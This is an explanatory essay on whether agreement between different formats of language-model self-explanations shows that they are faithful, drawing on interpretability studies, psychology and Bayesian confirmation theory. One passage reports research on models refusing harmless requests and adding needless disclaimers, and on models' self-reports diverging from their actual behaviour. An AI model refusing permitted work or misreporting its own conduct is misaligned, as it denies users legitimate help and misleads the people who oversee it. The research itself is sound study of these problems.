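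Nobody has a supply of truly faithful explanations to train on, so Doi and colleagues constructed likely ones. They replaced each word of a text in turn with [REDACTED] and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell:

influence of a word = probability of the answer with the word − probability of the answer without it

The most influential word then became the basis of the training example in every format. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate".

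| Format | Training example |
|---|---|
| Importance | hate |
| Redaction | I [REDACTED] waking up early |
| Counterfactual | I love waking up early |

They trained a separate copy of the model for each format and task, on about 50,000 such examples, and tested it on about 5,000 new texts. Their self-consistency check was harder to pass than the one Madsen and colleagues used, because "unknown" was not an option. For a positive tweet, the model passed only if blanking out a word made it call the tweet negative. The table gives the pass rates for tweets, with each trained model tested in the format it was trained on.

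| Format | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Many tweets have no single word that decides the model's answer, which limits how high these rates can be. Blanking out the most influential word changed the 13B model's answer for only 30.4% of a sample of 1,000 training tweets. Because there were only two possible answers, blanking out any other single word probably wouldn't have changed the answer for more tweets. The trained model's 25.5% is therefore about 84% of the achievable rate, compared with 46% before training. These percentages are rough because training also changed how the model classified tweets.

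Across all three tasks, training improved results in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and format. Training on the correct labels instead helped little or not at all in most cases, so extra practice at the task does not explain the improvement.

Doi and colleagues then tested each trained 13B model on the formats left out of its training, and report consistent improvements there too. On tweets, for example, the model trained only on importance explanations improved at both redactions and counterfactuals. The improvement on counterfactuals is notable because a counterfactual is a new text that contradicts the answer, whereas an importance explanation names a word that supports it.

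The evidence is much stronger for some formats than for others because the number of usable cases varied widely. Doi and colleagues counted only explanations that followed the instructions and listed, blanked out or edited exactly one word, which kept models from passing by covering more words.

| Format practised | Format tested | Tweets | Implication | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Redaction | 175 | 1,382 | 1 |
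| Importance | Counterfactual | 1,069 | 783 | 622 |
| Redaction | Importance | 3,293 | 3,371 | 4,776 |
| Redaction | Counterfactual | 96 | 410 | 30 |
| Counterfactual | Importance | 4,793 | 4,266 | 4,683 |
| Counterfactual | Redaction | 617 | 46 | 1 |

Two of the eighteen results rest on a single text each, and Doi and colleagues mark results based on fewer than 50 cases. Training also changed the number of usable cases. The 13B model produced 1,291 usable redactions of tweets before training, but only 175 after training on importance explanations. The pass rates before and after training therefore come from different sets of tweets, and the 175 may have been easier ones. Improvements in importance explanations are the most trustworthy, because most of the texts remained in the comparison.

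In all three formats, the training examples came from the same influential word, so a model could improve everywhere by learning to find the word most likely to tip the answer and then list it, blank it out or replace it as requested. The model might find that word through real access to its own decision process, or only through better general knowledge of which words tip this sort of decision. The three formats would improve together either way, so the transfer also can't show which explanation is right.

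To check whether the models had learned a fixed trick, Doi and colleagues looked at the most common words in the explanations that passed, for a model trained to give importance explanations on tweets. These included "not", "hate" and "love" for tweets, and "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for headlines. The words in its counterfactuals were different again. Doi and colleagues take this as a sign of a more general ability, but a habit of picking the word most typical of the answer would also produce different words for different tasks. For counterfactuals, they counted the words the model inserted, not the ones it replaced, so the lists don't show whether the formats targeted the same word, although this would be easy to count with one word per explanation.

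Other results suggest the skill is fairly narrow. Practising importance explanations on tweets raised the 13B model's pass rate by 7.2 percentage points on implication and 4.4 points on headlines, but practice in the other two formats did not reliably carry over to new tasks. When the prompt allowed explanations of any length, only importance explanations improved consistently at every length from one word to five.

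*Introspective Coupling*, by Guo, Ruis and colleagues, gives some reason to think that training can do more than teach a habit. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The resulting explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the model it had learned to explain. If the trained models had only imitated their training examples, their explanations should have fitted the other model better. The effect appeared only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour.

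To find out whether the same is true across formats, researchers could test decisions that can't be explained by picking one influential word, such as the verdict on the review with two words of praise. A model that had learned only to pick one word would fail at the importance explanation, and that skill wouldn't help it write a counterfactual that adds a complaint.

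## What could make the formats agree when all of them are wrong?

A model that guesses well can improve in all three formats at once and pick out the same word in each. The matrix doesn't rule this out, because its "trait" part includes any stock assumption all the formats share. Splitting that part in two shows how far agreement can mislead.

### Adding a common source to the score

score = trait + common source + error

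For the acting scores, the trait is how much the acting words influenced the verdict. The common source is anything else that raises or lowers the score in every format. For example, if a model always rates extravagant praise for the acting as important, it will pick out "superb" and pass over "competent" in all three formats, whether or not either word affected its verdict.

If the trait, the common source and the errors are unrelated to one another, and every format depends on them equally, then:

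correlation between two formats = trait share + common-source share

correlation between one format and the trait = √(trait share)

The table compares two invented models. One reports real influence, with a good deal of random error. The other mostly repeats an assumption.

| | Reports influence | Repeats an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trait share | .60 | .10 |
| Common-source share | 0 | .50 |
| Error share | .40 | .40 |
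| Correlation between two formats | .60 | .60 |
| Correlation of one format with the trait | .77 | .32 |
| Correlation of the average of three formats with the trait | .90 | .37 |

A researcher who has only the explanations sees a correlation of .60 between formats for both models, and the usual ways of improving a measurement don't help. Adding formats cancels out more of the random error, but for the model that repeats an assumption, even the average of unlimited formats would correlate with the trait at only √(.10/.60) = .41. Correcting for unreliability makes matters worse. If all the error is random, each format has a reliability of .60, and the attenuation formula raises both correlations from .60 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the formats measure the same thing once random error is removed, but for one of the models that thing is mostly an assumption.

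### Why this bias passes all four criteria

Now suppose the model has a separate assumption about the plot words, and that extravagant words about the plot are no more common in reviews with extravagant words about the acting than in other reviews. Suppose also that each format has a small bias of its own, such as a tendency towards long lists, which takes .15 out of the error share.

The acting scores from two formats still correlate at .60, which satisfies the criterion of convergent validity. The acting score from one format and the plot score from another correlate at 0, and the two scores within one format correlate at .15. Both are far below .60, so the formats also pass these two tests of discriminant validity. The remaining criterion requires the traits to show the same pattern of relationships in every triangle. They would do so if there were a third trait, because each format draws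 on the same assumptions and so reproduces the relationships among them.

Campbell and Fiske's criteria do detect other kinds of bias. A tendency to cover more words in some reviews than in others lowers discriminant validity. If only the counterfactual format exaggerates the importance of acting, its acting scores will diverge from those of the other formats, which lowers convergent validity. The criteria miss a bias only if it is specific to one trait and common to all the formats. An assumption about which words matter is such a bias, which makes it more worrying than most of the biases the matrix was built to find.

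### Weights, conversations and beliefs

The most obvious thing the formats share is the model's weights. When a separate model writes the counterfactuals, developers may train it on people's explanations and use the classifier only to filter the results. Madsen and colleagues therefore see little reason to think its counterfactuals represent the classifier. A self-explanation at least comes from the model being explained. But the shared weights also contain everything else the model has learned, including how people usually explain such verdicts.

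Formats can also agree because they share information from the conversation. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl and colleagues requested a key phrase and a counterfactual in separate chats so that neither could influence the other, but both chats began with the model's own verdict. In their example, a reviewer writes that a film hints it could be a blast, then adds "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 8B called the review negative, named that sentence as the most important phrase, and reversed the same sentence in its counterfactual. The two formats agree completely, but anyone who had read the review and knew the verdict would probably have chosen that sentence, so they could agree without any knowledge of how Llama decided.

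A model may get its beliefs about which words matter from human explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* that models adopt common properties of human explanations because their training text contains so many of them. One property they found in generated explanations is selectivity, which means mentioning some causes and leaving out others. A model that has learned from people which causes are worth mentioning can apply the same selection in every format. An example would be the method Claude described to Teofili and colleagues, which relied on how informative each field usually is.

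### Does masking do any harm?

Madsen and colleagues considered one shared cause. Text full of [REDACTED] markers is unlike most of the text that models learn from, and researchers call such input "out-of-distribution". A model might change its answer because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. That would make the self-consistency check for importance lists unreliable.

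They answer that in a redaction explanation the model writes the markers itself, so the masked text cannot be foreign to it. Because redactions and importance lists had similar pass rates, they conclude that masking causes no problem for the lists either.

Lists and redactions can both pass for the same wrong reason, because the model has to classify text with markers in both cases. If a few markers are enough to make a model answer "unknown", whatever they replace, both formats will pass often and at similar rates. The model may not read a marker normally even when it wrote the marker itself. The prompt told it which marker to use, and a model can follow an instruction to write something it has rarely seen.

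Madsen and colleagues also removed the warning about redacted words from the classification prompt, and accuracy hardly changed. But they measured accuracy on complete texts, so the result shows that the warning is harmless but doesn't show that the redaction markers are.

Randl and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave three models the titles of food recalls and asked them to name the type of hazard, then masked more and more of each title until nothing was left.

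| Model | Most common response to a fully masked food recall | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | "biological" | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | "foreign bodies" | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | a statement that the text is missing | 83% |

On fully masked film reviews, Gemma 2B always answered "negative", and only 19% of Llama 3 8B's answers mentioned that the review was missing. So a fully masked text can still push a model towards a particular answer, and which answer depends on the model and the task.

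This could easily create agreement between formats. Gemma 2B classified about 30% of the recalls as biological before any masking. It still answered "biological" once those titles were fully masked, no matter which explanation had set the masking order. In any format, an explanation that masked most of a title would therefore tend to fail on these recalls and pass on the rest. A researcher might conclude that the formats agree about which decisions the model can explain, when the pattern comes from the model's default answer.

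In Madsen and colleagues' test, unlike this one, the model could answer "unknown" and the prompt explained the marker. Both features probably help. The Gemma and Llama models also received different masking symbols, which may explain some of the difference between their results. Still, similar pass rates for two formats can't show that the explanations are correct when both formats depend on the same marker.

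Other researchers have treated masking as a problem. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) finds that masking more and more of a text's words moves it outside a classifier's normal range of input, and that masking important words can sometimes resemble an attack designed to fool the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes training a model on randomly masked text so that masks become familiar. It also compares the effect of masking supposedly important words with the effect of masking random ones. That comparison would be easy to add to the self-consistency check. If the model still classifies the film review as positive with "plot" masked, but answers "unknown" with "superb" masked, the marker alone can't have caused the "unknown" answer. For models that write text one word after another, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*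 (2024) replaces the highlighted words with fluent alternatives instead of masking them.

The marker can explain why explanations in two formats pass or fail together, but not why the model picks the same word in both, because the model chooses its words before anyone tests them. Assumptions about which words matter are a much better candidate for explaining that agreement.

### Do models explain themselves the way people would?

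If models learned such assumptions from people and rely on them, their explanations should resemble human explanations more than they resemble measurements of what happens inside the model. Randl and colleagues tested this on 200 food recalls and 200 short extracts from film reviews. Experts had marked the reason for each recall, and other annotators had marked the telling passages in the reviews.

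For comparison, the researchers calculated three importance scores from each model's internal numbers. Gradient times input estimates how strongly a small change to the model's representation of a word would affect its answer. The second score combines such estimates with attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each word when processing the others. The third estimates how the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output.

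On food recalls, the phrases models named as important correlated with the experts' markings. They also correlated with gradient times input in all three models, and with the attention-based score in Llama 3. On film reviews, the phrases again matched the human markings to varying degrees but did not correlate with any internal score.

The human markings correlated with the internal scores where the model's phrases did and nowhere else. Randl and colleagues infer that any link between self-explanations and internal scores is indirect. When a recall notice mentions salmonella, that word is obviously decisive, so the human markings, the model's explanation and the internal scores can all highlight it independently. When the evidence is spread over several sentences, the self-explanation stays closer to the human markings. Randl and colleagues describe the model's phrases as the most probable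 explanations given its training data. *Mind the Gap*, a later study from the same group, extends the work to larger models and a third task, and calls the phrases the model's "guess".

Internal scores are a doubtful standard. Randl and colleagues note that these scores often rate punctuation highly, because models need it to process a sentence even when it has little to do with the task. The three scores also behaved differently from one another. A lack of correlation with them is therefore weak evidence that a self-explanation is unfaithful. The faithfulness tests, which masked words in order of importance, are more informative. The human markings did about as well in them as the models' own phrases, so Randl and colleagues attributed the faithfulness of self-explanations to imitation of human judgement. If the phrases had reflected the models' actual reasons, they should have done better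 than markings by annotators who knew nothing about the models.

*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) reports somewhat more encouraging results. In its masking tests, self-explanations were at least as faithful as human ones. If they were reliably more faithful, imitation could not fully explain them, but this result allows for a tie. The steepest drop in performance also came from masking words in order of their measured effect on the model, not in the order the model gave, so the result is partly due to the measurement.

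The food recalls also show that formats can agree about a word when one of the explanations fails. When asked for a counterfactual, Llama 3 sometimes replaced "salmonella" with "e. coli", another biological hazard, and the Gemma models sometimes just put "salmonella" in bold. The key phrase and the counterfactual would agree perfectly in such cases. The models could find the word that looked important, but their counterfactuals for this task changed the answer only 11% to 41% of the time, depending on the model.

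### What happens when a prompt forces two formats to agree?

Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of asking ten open models for a counterfactual, using film reviews and pairs of sentences where one may imply the other. The plain prompt gave the model its verdict and asked for a minimal edit that would reverse it. The second version kept the original classification in the conversation. In the third, the model first listed the words that had caused its verdict, then wrote a counterfactual by changing only words from that list.

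If the model follows the third prompt, its importance list and counterfactual agree by construction. If agreement were a sign of faithfulness, one might expect the edits to work more often. The table averages the published results over all 20 combinations of model and task.

| Prompt | Flip rate | Edits that fall within evidence marked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 40% |
| With conversation history | 65% | 43% |
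| List the words first | 63% | 46% |

Listing the words first made the edits more human-like, but it barely affected the flip rate. Compared with the plain prompt, the share of edits within human-marked evidence rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, while the flip rate rose in eleven and fell in nine.

In their discussion, Kalyvas and colleagues go further and describe these counterfactuals as less faithful. That is true compared with the prompt with conversation history, which had the higher flip rate in 13 combinations, but not in general compared with the plain prompt. The three largest Qwen models did worse than with the plain prompt in all six of their combinations, by up to 11 percentage points, but Llama 8B improved from 80% to 94% on film reviews. In the abstract, Kalyvas and colleagues conclude only that the prompt did not consistently improve faithfulness, which is safer.

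The edits also became smaller in most combinations, so the prompt may have helped in a way the flip rate doesn't measure. But the experiment rules out a simple rule that more agreement between a list and a counterfactual, or a closer match with human evidence, means the counterfactual is more likely to work.

### People also agree about reasons they don't have

Psychologists have described the same problem in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often explain their own judgements by working out what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing what did. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have considered why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody they strongly disliked had come.

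The most useful evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which the article reports. Women read a long file about a job applicant and rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five facts between readers: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during the interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. This let them calculate how much each fact actually changed the ratings.

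The readers then estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who never saw a file estimated how much each fact would influence them.

| Rating | Correlation between readers' and outsiders' estimates | Correlation between readers' estimates and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathetic | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligent | .99 | .94 |
| Flexible | .77 | .11 |

For likeability, the two groups agreed at .89 about influences that they both got wrong. They had different information, and only one group had made the judgement, but both apparently relied on the same ideas about what makes a person likeable. For intelligence, the readers were almost perfectly accurate, and so were the outsiders, at .98. The common belief that good grades suggest intelligence was correct in this case.

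Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a person's accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has only a general description of the situation. They recommend using such guesses as a control, for instance by asking a stockbroker which factors the average stockbroker relies on.

Each correlation in the table compares only five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so the exact values are very uncertain. Averages can also hide individuals who do know what influenced them. Critics later reanalysed the experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes. The experiment still illustrates how close agreement and poor accuracy can occur together, even if it exaggerates how little people know about themselves. Results from people also don't prove anything about language models, which might have more or less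 access to their own workings than people do.

### What questionnaires for models have in common

Researchers also give models questionnaires about personality and behaviour. These concern a model's general tendencies, not its reasons for one decision, but they offer many more self-reports to compare.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on topics ranging from empathy to emotion regulation. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores, and 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it more strongly than .50, either positively or negatively. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about feelings and inner experience, while those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Two questionnaires could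 therefore agree about a model because both pick up this general way of responding, even if they are meant to measure largely unrelated things. But the researchers could only partly identify the dimension. Six properties of the questions, as rated by people, explained 22.1% of the variation in how closely individual questions were related to it.

A prompt can add a common source of agreement, as a study with two personality inventories shows. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave both inventories to the same models to test convergent and discriminant validity. A model might answer much the same way every time, so the researchers created variation by adding short biographies to the prompts, such as one about an animal shelter worker who loves mushroom ravioli. They used the same biographies for both inventories, so if the scores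 rise and fall together, the model has portrayed each character consistently. That suits a study of the personalities models can simulate, but it is weak evidence of how a model behaves without a biography.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares models' self-reports with their behaviour. Its author, Contreras, wrote 300 questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding needless disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The resulting scales were highly consistent, with reliabilities of at least .93. Contreras then collected the models' responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. On average, the self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only .09. For caution, which people rated most reliably, the correlation was −.14. The highest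 correlation was .40, for wordiness, but with so few models even that could be due to chance.

Some of these results are evidence against a common source dominating every kind of self-report. Contreras also asked about the same habits through short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the direct questions were almost unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios, with an average correlation of −.07. So changing the format can be enough to remove agreement, as it was when Teofili and colleagues compared scores for fields with scores for words.

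Another result suggests that answers from different models can also share a common source. On a scale for how responsive and helpful a model is, self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by three other language models, but only at .18 with ratings by people. None of the three rated models from its own developer. Contreras considers this only suggestive because it rests on a single test with 25 models. If it holds up, models trained on similar text may share ideas about what a good assistant is like, and a second model's agreement with a self-report would be less independent than it looks.

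### When the common source is right

Accurate self-knowledge would also be a common source. If a model had a reliable record of what drove its verdict and used it for every explanation, the formats would agree because they were all correct. In the formula, that contribution belongs to the trait part. Finding that several formats depend on one source therefore doesn't discredit them unless someone also shows that the source is wrong.

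An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues makes self-knowledge of this kind more credible. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how they trained two OpenAI models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives the details. Each simulated decision-maker had five random weights for how much it cared about different features of the options. The training examples included its choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature, the reports correlated with the true weights at .54 and .50. For untrained models, which could rely only on common sense, the correlations were .10 and −.01.

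Common assumptions can't explain this result, because nobody could guess random weights. But the models may have retrieved a fact about their preferences that was stored during training, rather than observed their decisions as they made them. A person might similarly know they prefer window seats without remembering why they chose a particular one. Such a fact would be accurate for typical choices but could be wrong about an unusual one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also suggests that models have some advantage in explaining themselves, finding that self-explanations predict a model's behaviour better than other models' explanations do.

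As Madsen and colleagues noted, a model that decides as people do can also be right about itself just by making a human-like guess. That may be why the human markings were faithful in the tests by Randl and colleagues. The results from Kalyvas and colleagues also fit this explanation. Larger models changed their own answers more often and made a larger share of their edits within the evidence that people had marked. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models may simply decide more like people, which would make a human-like guess correct more often.

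The formula can include this possibility. Suppose a model has no access to its reasons, so that its explanations consist of a common assumption (.60) and error (.40). The assumption is no longer unrelated to the trait, and its correlation with the words' real influence is .90 because the model usually decides as people would. Each format then correlates with real influence at:

.90 × √.60 = .70

That is nearly as good as the .77 for the model that reports its actual reasons. For many purposes, a user may not care about the difference.

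The difference matters when a decision is unusual. If the assumption correlates with real influence at only .20 for some group of decisions, each format's accuracy falls to .20 × √.60 = .15, while agreement between formats can stay at .60. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to fail in the same way when the true cause is implausible, such as the order in which someone sees the options, something that did not happen, or a small cause with a large effect. A language model's verdict could likewise depend on the position of a sentence or on a remark that the reviewer left out, and a guess would probably miss such a cause in every format.

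## How much should agreement raise confidence?

When every format repeats the same guess, the guess is still evidence, but a user should count it only once. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, shows how large the error is if the user counts it three times.

### One report, three reports and three copies

Suppose a user thinks there is a .5 chance that a model relied on a particular word. An explanation in any format names that word with probability .8 if the model relied on it and .3 if it did not. (The numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

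new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the model relied on the word / chance of the evidence if it did not)

The old odds are .5/.5 = 1. One explanation that names the word multiplies them by .8/.3 = 2.67, so the new odds are 2.67 and the new probability is 2.67/3.67 = .73.

The effect of two more explanations on confidence depends on whether the explanations are independent. They are independent if, once we know whether the model relied on the word, knowing what one explanation names doesn't help us predict what another will name. Three independent explanations that name the word multiply the odds by 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67 = 18.96, which raises the probability to .95. If the model instead picks a word once and presents it in three layouts, the chance that all three explanations name the word is the same as the chance that one does, so the probability stays at .73.

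Users seldom know whether the explanations are independent or copies. Suppose they consider both equally likely. The chance that all three explanations name the word is then (.8³ + .8)/2 = .656 if the model relied on it and (.3³ + .3)/2 = .164 if it did not, so the probability that the model relied on the word is .80. This is closer to the .73 for copies than to the .95 for independent explanations because copies agree more often, so agreement raises the probability of copying from .50 to .67.

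### Obvious and unexpected words

"Superb" is such an obvious choice that an explanation might well name it even if it had no effect on the verdict. If the chance of that is .75, one explanation that names it multiplies the odds by only .8/.75 = 1.07 and raises the probability from .50 to .52. Three independent explanations that name it would raise the probability to only .55. Even if explanations always named a word the model relied on, one explanation would raise the probability to only .57.

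For the quirky model, the word "acting" makes a positive verdict more likely. A user who knows nothing about the quirk might put the probability that "acting" mattered at .10. Suppose an explanation names the word with probability .40 if the model relied on it, since unusual causes are easy to miss, and .05 if it did not. One explanation that names it then multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the probability to .47, and three independent explanations that all name it would raise the probability to .98.

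Agreement on an unexpected word should therefore change the user's mind more than agreement on an expected one. The user may still end up less sure about "acting" than about a word that seemed likely from the start. Someone who has read many film reviews might reasonably give "superb" a .90 chance before seeing any explanation. If the model named "superb" from the same general knowledge, the user has already taken that knowledge into account and shouldn't count it again.

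The share of outsiders who name a word is a rough estimate of how often a guess would produce it, much like the control that Nisbett and Wilson recommended. This estimate can be too low if the model has an odd habit, such as naming "acting" for nearly every review that contains the word. The choice would surprise people, but it wouldn't be good evidence about any particular verdict.

### Is a second source better than a second reading?

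Philosophers of science have studied a more general version of this problem. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), found exceptions. In their model, an instrument is either reliable or unreliable, and the user doesn't know which. A reliable instrument always gives the correct answer. An unreliable one reports at random, with the same fixed probability of a positive report each time, whatever the truth is.

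They compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two independent instruments. When both reports concern the same observation, the independent instruments provide stronger evidence if:

(1 − chance that an instrument is reliable) × (1 − chance that an unreliable instrument gives a positive report) < .5

Two positive reports from the same instrument can raise confidence more than one report from each of two instruments. This can happen when an instrument that produces reports at random would rarely give a positive one. Two positive reports in a row then suggest that the instrument is reliable, which makes both reports more believable. The effect is largest when the user had little trust in the instrument to begin with.

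In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects that unreliable sources in science rarely report at random. Someone who calculates a correlation twice from the same misleading data will get the same misleading number both times. Claveau therefore assumes that an unreliable source has a fixed bias towards either a positive or a negative report. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, and two fully independent sources are always better.

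The table applies both models to whether a language model relied on a word, starting from a probability of .50. The earlier figures of .8 and .3 correspond to a source that is reliable half the time and otherwise names the word with probability .6. Such a source names the word with probability .5 + (.5 × .6) = .8 if the model relied on the word, and .5 × .6 = .3 if it did not. In the other column, the source is reliable with probability .2 and, when unreliable, names the word with probability .2.

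| Evidence | Earlier figures | Low trust, unexpected word |
|---|---|---|
| One report | .73 | .69 |
| Two reports from independent sources | .88 | .84 |
| Two reports from one source that guesses afresh each time | .79 | .88 |
| Two reports from one source with a fixed bias | .73 | .69 |

How much agreement on an unexpected word should raise confidence depends largely on what kind of error the model makes. If it picks words haphazardly, it is unlikely to pick "acting" twice. But a fixed bias, such as a stock assumption about which words matter, will produce the same word every time. Real models probably make both kinds of error. Teofili and colleagues found that importance rankings changed noticeably with the prompt, so repeated requests should cancel out some of the error but not all of it.

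*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models assume an unreliable source provides no information. A stock assumption does provide some, because it is often right, but it provides little to a user who already shares it.

Claveau's main example shows why it matters where two sources overlap. In 2011, the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that apparently travelled faster than light. If the researchers had repeated the measurement with exactly the same equipment, getting the same result would probably have convinced nobody. The ICARUS experiment used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could measure the speed correctly even if OPERA's detector was faulty. The official explanation is now that OPERA's detector was defective. With self-explanations, the suspected fault is in the model's assumptions, and changing the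 format doesn't change those assumptions.

### When more agreement lowers confidence

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report can reduce confidence in a hypothesis when one instrument tests two different consequences of it. Claveau and Grenier (2019), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give an example with a source that is biased when unreliable. The hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%, and the source has a 75% chance of being reliable. Each consequence holds 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false.

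| | Before any report | After one positive report | After two positive reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis | .50 | .79 | .67 |
| Probability that the source is biased towards positive reports | .08 | .39 | .67 |

Even if the hypothesis is true, its two consequences will rarely both be true. So two positive reports are more likely to come from a source that always gives positive reports.

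Too much agreement among self-explanations can also be suspicious, because faithful explanations in different formats will sometimes pick out different words. If, for each of several hundred reviews, a model gave the same word in every format, copying would account for the agreement better than faithfulness would.

Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety-of-evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. It did hold for most of the values they considered when they compared tests of one consequence with tests of two. (Another group of exceptions is in dispute. Claveau had found that a small increase in independence between sources could weaken the evidence if each had less than a .18 chance of being reliable. Landes, in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent, and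 that these exceptions disappear with a better one. The example in the table doesn't use that measure.)

### Which rival explanations can another format rule out?

Independence may be the wrong thing to look for. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that scientists often learn a lot from experiments that are far from independent. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains suspended in water kept moving. He first suspected that their unusual size and shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. He later saw the same motion in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause.

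These experiments differed in little except the particles. If the water or the lighting had made one of them misleading, the others probably would have been misleading too. They were still useful because each could rule out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. Much later, the physicist Jean Perrin cited them as evidence that the motion came from invisible movements within the fluid.

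By Schupbach's test, a new method adds the right kind of variety if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts that the method will give the same result and some surviving rival strongly predicts that it won't. So the three formats can be useful without being independent. Suppose a model lists "superb" as the important word in the film review, and the user then asks for a counterfactual. The table shows what the counterfactual can rule out if it also changes "superb".

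| Rival explanation for the listed word | Does it predict that the counterfactual will change the same word? | Does agreement rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The model picked a word at random | No | Largely |
| The model tends to list the last word of a text | Probably not | Largely |
| The model copied its earlier answer | Yes, if both requests are in one conversation | Only if the user makes the requests separately |
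| The model assumes that strong praise decides film reviews | Yes | No |

A redaction would rule out less than a counterfactual here. The model has to pick out words for a redaction, as it does for a list, so a habit of choosing the last word could easily affect both. Once the user has all three formats, a fourth would probably add very little, because most of the rival explanations it could eliminate would already have been ruled out.

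Schupbach also works out how much a successful test should raise confidence. When the explanations are mutually exclusive, the gain depends on how plausible the eliminated rival was and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. Suppose a user gives a .4 chance that the list is a genuine report of what drove the verdict, .3 that it reflects a habit specific to lists, and .3 that it reflects a stock assumption. If the counterfactual eliminates the habit, the probability of a genuine report rises to .4/.7 = .57, but the probability of a stock assumption also rises, to .43. Agreement from further formats will not change these numbers if both remaining explanations predict it equally well.

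The .57 is the probability that the list reports a real influence, not the probability that "superb" mattered, because a stock assumption can also be correct. Schupbach allows two explanations to compete even when both could be true, as long as accepting one removes the need for the other. The two accounts of agreement fit that description fairly well.

To tell the remaining two explanations apart, a user needs a case where they predict different words, such as the quirky model's reliance on "acting". The user must also know about the quirk from another source.

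In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account of robustness for theoretical models, where researchers vary assumptions rather than physical conditions. Requests to a language model are closer to experiments, so the comparison with Brown's particles seems reasonable.

### Should researchers grade explanations by their agreement?

Researchers have also argued about what agreement between explanation algorithms shows. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions, partly because they correlate weakly with other importance scores. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had improved attention as an explanation. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and recommend that researchers stop.

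They compared attention with five algorithms: LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two both approximate Shapley values, but Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. They applied all of them to two text classifiers. One was a BiLSTM, an older type of network, and the other was DistilBERT, a small model with the transformer design that most large language models use. For each of five datasets, they used each method to rank the words in 500 texts and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

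| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average between algorithms, without the closely related pairs | .43 | .11 |
| Average between attention and the algorithms | .18 | .17 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | .65 to .97 | .39 to .55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | .58 to .87 | .45 to .60 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | .22 to .81 | .04 to .18 |

Across both classifiers, agreement averaged .27 between algorithms and .17 between algorithms and attention. Neely and colleagues excluded the closely related pairs from these averages because their similar design inflates their agreement. Those pairs may be the most informative part of the study for understanding self-explanations. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to estimate the same quantity, yet on DistilBERT each agreed far more closely with the algorithm it builds on than with the other SHAP method. In Campbell and Fiske's terms,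 agreement there depended much more on shared method than on shared trait.

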